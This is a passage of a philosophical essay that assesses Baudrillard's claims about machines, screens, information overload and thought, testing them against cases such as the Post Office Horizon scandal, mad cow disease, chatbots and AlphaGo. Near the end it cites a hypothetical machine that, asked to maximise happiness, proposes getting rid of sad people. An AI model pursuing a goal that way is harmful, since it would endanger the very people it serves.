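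A formal right to overrule a machine may go unused. A loan officer may be free to reject a credit score, but if she has to justify every exception in writing and takes the blame when a borrower defaults, she will soon stop making exceptions. Her bank could change its rules, so this is not the final surrender Baudrillard describes. But the longer the rules stay in place, the fewer people at the bank will know how to judge a borrower without the score. His argument holds for decisions that people can no longer take back from computers, and those are a small part of what they hand over.

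The claim that losing the will is worse than the bomb is much harder to accept. Baudrillard says it is worse "symbolically, metaphysically", which may mean that he isn't weighing it against deaths at all, but then it is unclear what "worse" means. If he is, the deaths count heavily against his claim. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Guenther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* puts the deaths at Hiroshima at 70,000, and MacArthur wanted up to 50 bombs. Giving up a decision, unlike death, may also be reversible.

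The best defence is Anders's remark that a calculation of profit and loss could also have approved the destruction of whole countries. This is a good reason to fear such a procedure, but only because of the killing it might permit, so it cannot show that the procedure is worse than the killing. Human judgement did not spare the Koreans either. People ordered all of the widespread and continuous firebombing of North Korea, mostly with napalm, that History News Network's *Why Did Truman Really Fire MacArthur?* describes.

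### The argument from excess

Baudrillard argues that machines harm people by working too well. In French, *chômage technique* (technical unemployment) usually means that a factory has sent its workers home because a machine has broken down. Baudrillard applies the phrase to the opposite case, in which machines now perform so well that people have nothing left to do with their lives. He calls this a "mental and existential" unemployment that goes far beyond the loss of jobs.

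Baudrillard also argues that people's capacity for enjoyment runs out, although employers can exploit them as workers almost without limit. Ecology has made economists question their assumption that natural resources are infinite, but he says they still assume that people can always absorb more happiness. Businesses have worked hard since 1929 to make demand grow as fast as production. Baudrillard thinks that vital energy depends on never quite reaching the limit of what one can do or have, and that technology now fulfils desires before they have had time to form.

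In Baudrillard's account, earlier revolts came from want and servitude. He argues that people now suffer from abundance and "unconditional" care, so they revolt against tolerance, openness and whoever decides what is good for them.

Suppose a widower's children arrange for a cleaner, a taxi account and a hot meal every day. Everything works, and he can't decently complain. After a few months he starts leaving the meals on the step and cooking badly for himself. The help is a gift he cannot reciprocate, and the only response left to him is to refuse the meals.

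The argument works less well for whole societies. Growth supplies necessities as well as pleasures, and people still need more of some of them, such as drugs that cure malaria. When Baudrillard gave the lecture, well over a billion people were living on less than about $1.25 a day. Many young people in the French suburbs that rioted were unemployed in the ordinary sense rather than the existential one. And machines have not left most people with nothing to do. When washing machines became common, for example, households washed their clothes more often.

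The argument from excess also conflicts with the one about MacArthur, in which people give up their will for good. In the argument from excess, the limits of people's appetite form what Baudrillard calls an uncrossable "line of resistance" to growth. If people can still resist, the machines have not permanently disqualified them.

Baudrillard also says that people are no longer aware of this revolution, but in November 2026 they were arguing about it in public. According to The Science Diplomat, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, and on 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Baudrillard might have answered that these governments feared losing control of machines but had not noticed what machines had already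 done to people. Anders, however, had noticed it fifty years before the Baku lecture.

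## Screens, information overload and the survival of thought

On pages 111 to 115, *Exiles from Dialogue* gives its own account of what machines do to people, starting from the Borges fable that had once given Baudrillard hope. In the fable, an empire imprisons the peoples it has defeated behind mirrors, where they can only reflect their conquerors. They gradually stop resembling the conquerors, and finally pass through the glass and invade. Gane quotes at length the argument that follows the fable, credits all of it to Baudrillard, and reports no objection from Valiente Noailles.

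### From the mirror to the screen

Baudrillard reads the fable as the "whole story of representation". Behind every image, and perhaps every concept, he sees someone defeated who has disappeared but is not dead. Suppose a doctor writes "anxious" in a patient's file, and for a year the doctor's colleagues see an anxious woman. When another hospital finds that the patient has a heart condition, the word no longer fits and they have to look at her again.

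On this account, representation is "a slave condition", but Baudrillard does not want to lose it. Language is part of the material world, as sound or ink, but also stands apart from it because it works through concepts. Neither language nor the world dominates the other, and thought depends on the distance between them. A nurse could ask whether a patient was really anxious only because the word "anxious" was distinct from the patient herself.

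The screen removes this distance. In Baudrillard's view, digital signs are "no longer signs but ciphers", marks that trigger an action without representing anything. When a shopper presses "Pay" on her phone, the button makes the payment rather than describing it, so there is no description to check for accuracy. Baudrillard concludes that the virtual world has "swallowed its own mirror". Because it has nothing outside itself to match, it gives people no reason to question it and can go on indefinitely.

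For Baudrillard, the peoples imprisoned behind the mirror live under domination, but losing the mirror is worse. They can see their enemy and have a way out, whereas screens belong to hegemony, and what people do in front of them is "perfect obedience to the cybernetic command". Dağ (2025), in *Jean Baudrillard'ın Teknoloji Felsefesi ve Simülasyon Kuramı Bağlamında Dijitalleşme, Yapay Zekâ (YZ)*, points out that Baudrillard connected hegemony with the origin of the word "cyber", which relates to piloting. Such a system steers people without ruling them directly. Baudrillard made a related point earlier, in *The Perfect Crime* (1995), writing that a spectacle leaves its audience room to criticise it, while a virtual world turns the audience into actors.

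The argument exaggerates how much has changed. Words did things long before computers, as the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s. A bride who says "I do" at her wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage, and she can still think afterwards about whether it was a good idea. The shopper who pressed "Pay" can look at her bank statement, see that the shop has charged her twice and complain. Baudrillard's argument requires screens to carry only ciphers, but the bank statement is also on a screen, and it is an ordinary sign that represents what she was charged.

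### The clerks and their flowers

Baudrillard gives the example of post office clerks, who he says used to do manual and even mental work and now each have a screen. They are still human beings, but the screen has consigned them to virtuality, much as the empire made Borges's peoples resemble their masters. They put flowers on their computers to stay alive and avoid becoming extensions of their machines, which he compares to weeping over their own graves. The example is probably Baudrillard's, since Gane's note on the passage also refers to *The Intelligence of Evil*, which Baudrillard wrote alone.

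There is some truth in this. When a post office's computer system is down, the clerk can't sell a stamp even if she has stamps in the drawer and the customer has the right money. The flowers are weaker evidence, because people put flowers on their desks before they had computers. Baudrillard, who refused to use a computer, also doesn't report asking the clerks why they had flowers.

The clerks also weaken Baudrillard's argument, because if they think up ways to stay alive, they are not totally obedient. Gane notes that Baudrillard had used the same fable in *Impossible Exchange* (1999) to describe people who hid in the "statistical shadows" of opinion polls by abstaining or giving ambiguous answers. People still do something similar when they give a website a false date of birth.

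The case of Horizon, an accounting system that British post offices used from 1999, fits his theory better than the flowers do. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, many of whom insisted that the figures were wrong. For years the Post Office and the courts treated the screen as its own truth, much as Baudrillard describes. But in 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in the software could produce false shortfalls. The actual cash had existed outside the screen all along, and the figures did not match it.

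### Information as animal meal

According to the dialogues, the virtual world responds "only with sterilized information", stripped of every connotation of feeling or meaning. A man whose mother has had a fall might once have received a letter from his brother and noticed the shaky handwriting and what the letter left out. Now he may see the word "Admitted" on a hospital website. This is accurate and reaches him sooner, but he can't learn from it how his brother is taking the news.

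In the Baku lecture, Baudrillard uses a cruder image when he asks whether people are like the "poor mad cow", stuffed with a strange meal of pulverised messages, advertising and ground-up news. Before the mad cow disease epidemic, processing plants cooked cattle and sheep carcasses and ground them into a protein powder, which farmers fed to cattle. The infectious agent survived the cooking. The disease left the cattle's brains full of tiny holes, and Baudrillard thinks the human species is going the same way.

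The comparison also concerns what is consumed. The cattle were eating cattle, which Baudrillard calls an "incestuous confusion", and much of what the media publish is likewise made from other media. A woman hears in the morning that a river has flooded the next town. By evening she has read thirty items about it, including reactions to the news and an article about the reactions, but she knows little more about the flood than when she first heard of it.

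The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Information is sterile in the dialogues, but in the lecture it infects people. The lecture also makes the world's computer networks part of a "panic space" in which alarm over bird flu spreads almost instantly, and panic is hardly information without feeling. The animal meal suggests a way to connect the accounts. Processing made the carcasses unrecognisable but left the part that did the harm. Perhaps the networks similarly strip out context but still transmit fear. Baudrillard does not say this, but it would make his account more plausible than reading "sterilized" literally would.

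Baudrillard also argues that fighting such disorders with more control is absurd. He was wrong about mad cow disease. Britain banned the feed that spread it in 1988, and cases fell from more than 36,000 in 1992 to a few hundred in 2005. Readers can also change what they take in. The woman reading about the flood, for example, could ring someone who lives there. Gane mentions Baudrillard's long-standing disagreement with the Italian writer Umberto Eco, who argued that people could find ways to deal critically with new technology, and the history of the epidemic supports Eco.

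### Whether language models refute the point about ciphers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, seem to be an obvious counterexample to the claim that digital signs carry no feeling. They write fluent love letters and condolence messages that people cry over.

In a passage Gane quotes from *Impossible Exchange*, Baudrillard says that pleasure, the "intoxication of functioning, of living", separates people from even the most intelligent machines. He adds that machines will at most learn to "give signs of pleasure", which is a fair prediction of chatbots that say they are delighted to help. Their warm prose therefore does not refute him, because he denied only that machines would feel the pleasure they expressed.

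Caruso (2025), in *L'intelligenza artificiale ne Il patto di lucidità o l'intelligenza del male*, gives a technical version of the reply. A generative model turns its data into vectors, lists of numbers that place words nearer to or further from one another. Caruso argues that the model's sentences are therefore ciphers that look like language. On this view, it can describe a tropical country without knowing what one is, because it only needs the numbers for "country" and "tropical" and whatever lies near them.

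But we can't tell whether a machine's sentences refer to anything just from the fact that it works with numbers. A digital recording of a dead father's voice is also a string of numbers, and his daughter still hears him. The model's numbers come from what people wrote about real places, so they preserve some information about those places. Most importantly, its sentences can be wrong. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. If the citations had been pure ciphers, with no real cases they were supposed to match, the judge would have had no grounds for the fine.

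Caruso also mentions a generated picture of a fire at the Pentagon. When it spread online in May 2023, American share prices dipped for a few minutes, so the picture worked like a cipher, affecting the market without any fire. Prices recovered after the local fire department announced that there was no fire. Baudrillard was right that a sign can act on the world before anyone checks it against the world, but wrong to think that checking had become impossible. The check may still come too late for someone who sold in those few minutes.

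### Thought against intelligence

In *Exiles from Dialogue*, Baudrillard and Valiente Noailles ask why there is nothing rather than something, reversing the traditional philosophical question. They hold that thought should challenge reality, even to the point of making it disappear, rather than try to verify it. In their view, the world comes to people as an enigma, and people should give it back more enigmatic. This makes thought a kind of symbolic exchange, in which people answer a gift with a larger one.

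When a small child asks where yesterday goes, a parent may explain that the earth turns. The explanation is correct, but it doesn't answer the child's question. The child has made an everyday word strange, which is closer to what Baudrillard means by thinking than the parent's explanation is.

Baudrillard also denies that thought belongs only to the person who has it. He and Valiente Noailles called one of their chapters "It's the inhuman that thinks us", and Caruso finds the same idea in *The Intelligence of Evil*, where the world that people think about also thinks them. Gane adds that by "the inhuman" Baudrillard also meant the sphere of the gods. The claim that the world thinks us is hard to believe literally, but a modest version is easier to accept. A gardener plants a border in heavy clay, and half of it dies. After twenty years she sees every plot in terms of drainage and frost, because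 the clay has shaped her thinking as much as any book has.

Intelligence, unlike thought, is for solving problems. Baudrillard says that stupidity follows intelligence like a shadow, and that only thought, or lucidity, escapes the contest between the two. Caruso quotes him as saying that artificial intelligence is stupid because it wants to be free of all stupidity. Baudrillard considered it the easiest solution for people who cannot face thought. Dağ reports his view that such machines are only the spectacle of thought, and that people dream of brilliant machines because they have despaired of their own originality.

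The drawback of this way of thinking is that someone who does not care to verify things will repeat untrue stories, as Baudrillard did with MacArthur's computers. He could answer that checking facts is the role of intelligence and that thought has a different role. But then we need intelligence as well as thought, and he has less reason to look down on intelligence.

### Whether a machine that proves theorems thinks

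Machines can also prove theorems. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is not thought by Baudrillard's definition, because a proof removes an enigma, and a proof that a machine can check is pure verification.

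If proving a theorem isn't thinking, as the definition implies, then no machine proof can count as thought, but Euclid and other human mathematicians weren't thinking when they proved their theorems either. The definition therefore distinguishes between two activities rather than between people and machines, and people spend most of their time on the activity Baudrillard valued less.

A move in the board game go is harder for Baudrillard to dismiss. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals who studied its play began to use moves they had been taught to avoid. The program upset what experts had believed for generations, which sounds much like challenging reality. Baudrillard could say that go has fixed rules and a winner, so the program had only solved a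 problem. Yet the move also left players wondering why it worked, and the game may have become more mysterious to them.

Baudrillard could also say that a result counts only if somebody takes pleasure in it or is seduced by it, but then no performance by a machine could prove him wrong. A language model can already write paradoxes about the disappearance of reality, some of them passable imitations of his own. He would call them signs of thought with no thought behind them. He might be right, but people also judge one another's thinking by its signs, and he gives no other way to tell whether someone is thinking.

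One testable version of the claim is that people will stop thinking once machines do their intelligent work for them. Chess is a small piece of evidence against it, since people still work out their own moves even though IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

### The something that resists

Baudrillard sometimes allowed that thought might survive. In a 2003 interview, which Gane quotes, he said he would have given up writing if he weren't convinced that there is "something in the human being that fights and resists". He said it could not become universal or enter into any standard exchange. He thought nobody could tell whether people would ever do anything positive with it, and he found "scope for optimism" in that uncertainty.

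Gane takes this as a sign that Baudrillard, whom most readers consider an anti-humanist, was moving towards a humanism of his own. This humanism would assume no fixed human essence and would not rest on human rights. It would be marked by qualities such as humour, artifice, pleasure, imperfection and vulnerability. It would also defend the inhuman, because Baudrillard thought that a humanity defined by excluding everything else was laughable. Gane's strongest evidence is the end of *Passwords*, where Baudrillard writes that thought must be an "element of catastrophe" but must also "remain humanist, concerned for the human".

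The reading is persuasive, but the dates suggest a slightly different account, in which Baudrillard had been concerned for the human for years and his late pessimism put that concern under strain. *Passwords* came out in French in 2000 and the interview took place in 2003. Both came before the crisis that Gane places after *The Intelligence of Evil*, and before the pages about the screen, where Baudrillard doubts that whatever has disappeared behind it will ever come back. The concern survived, since the epigraph of the Baku lecture, with its fear of a world without people, dates from 2006.

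Caruso places the resistance in each of us and describes how it might work with artificial intelligence. A lucid person watches the machine's excessive clarity collapse by itself rather than rejecting its output. If a school reduced a child to a complete profile of biometric data and test results, the profile would make people ask what had become of the child's imagination. If someone asked a machine to maximise happiness, it might propose getting rid of everyone who is sad, which would raise the average and horrify us. The second example is already dated, because a current chatbot would probably object to that proposal, having been trained on a great deal of writing about human dignity.

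Watching is also not enough, since Horizon did not collapse by itself. The people it had ruined campaigned for years, and 555 of them took the Post Office to court. They needed verification, and the software's own error logs helped to prove them right.
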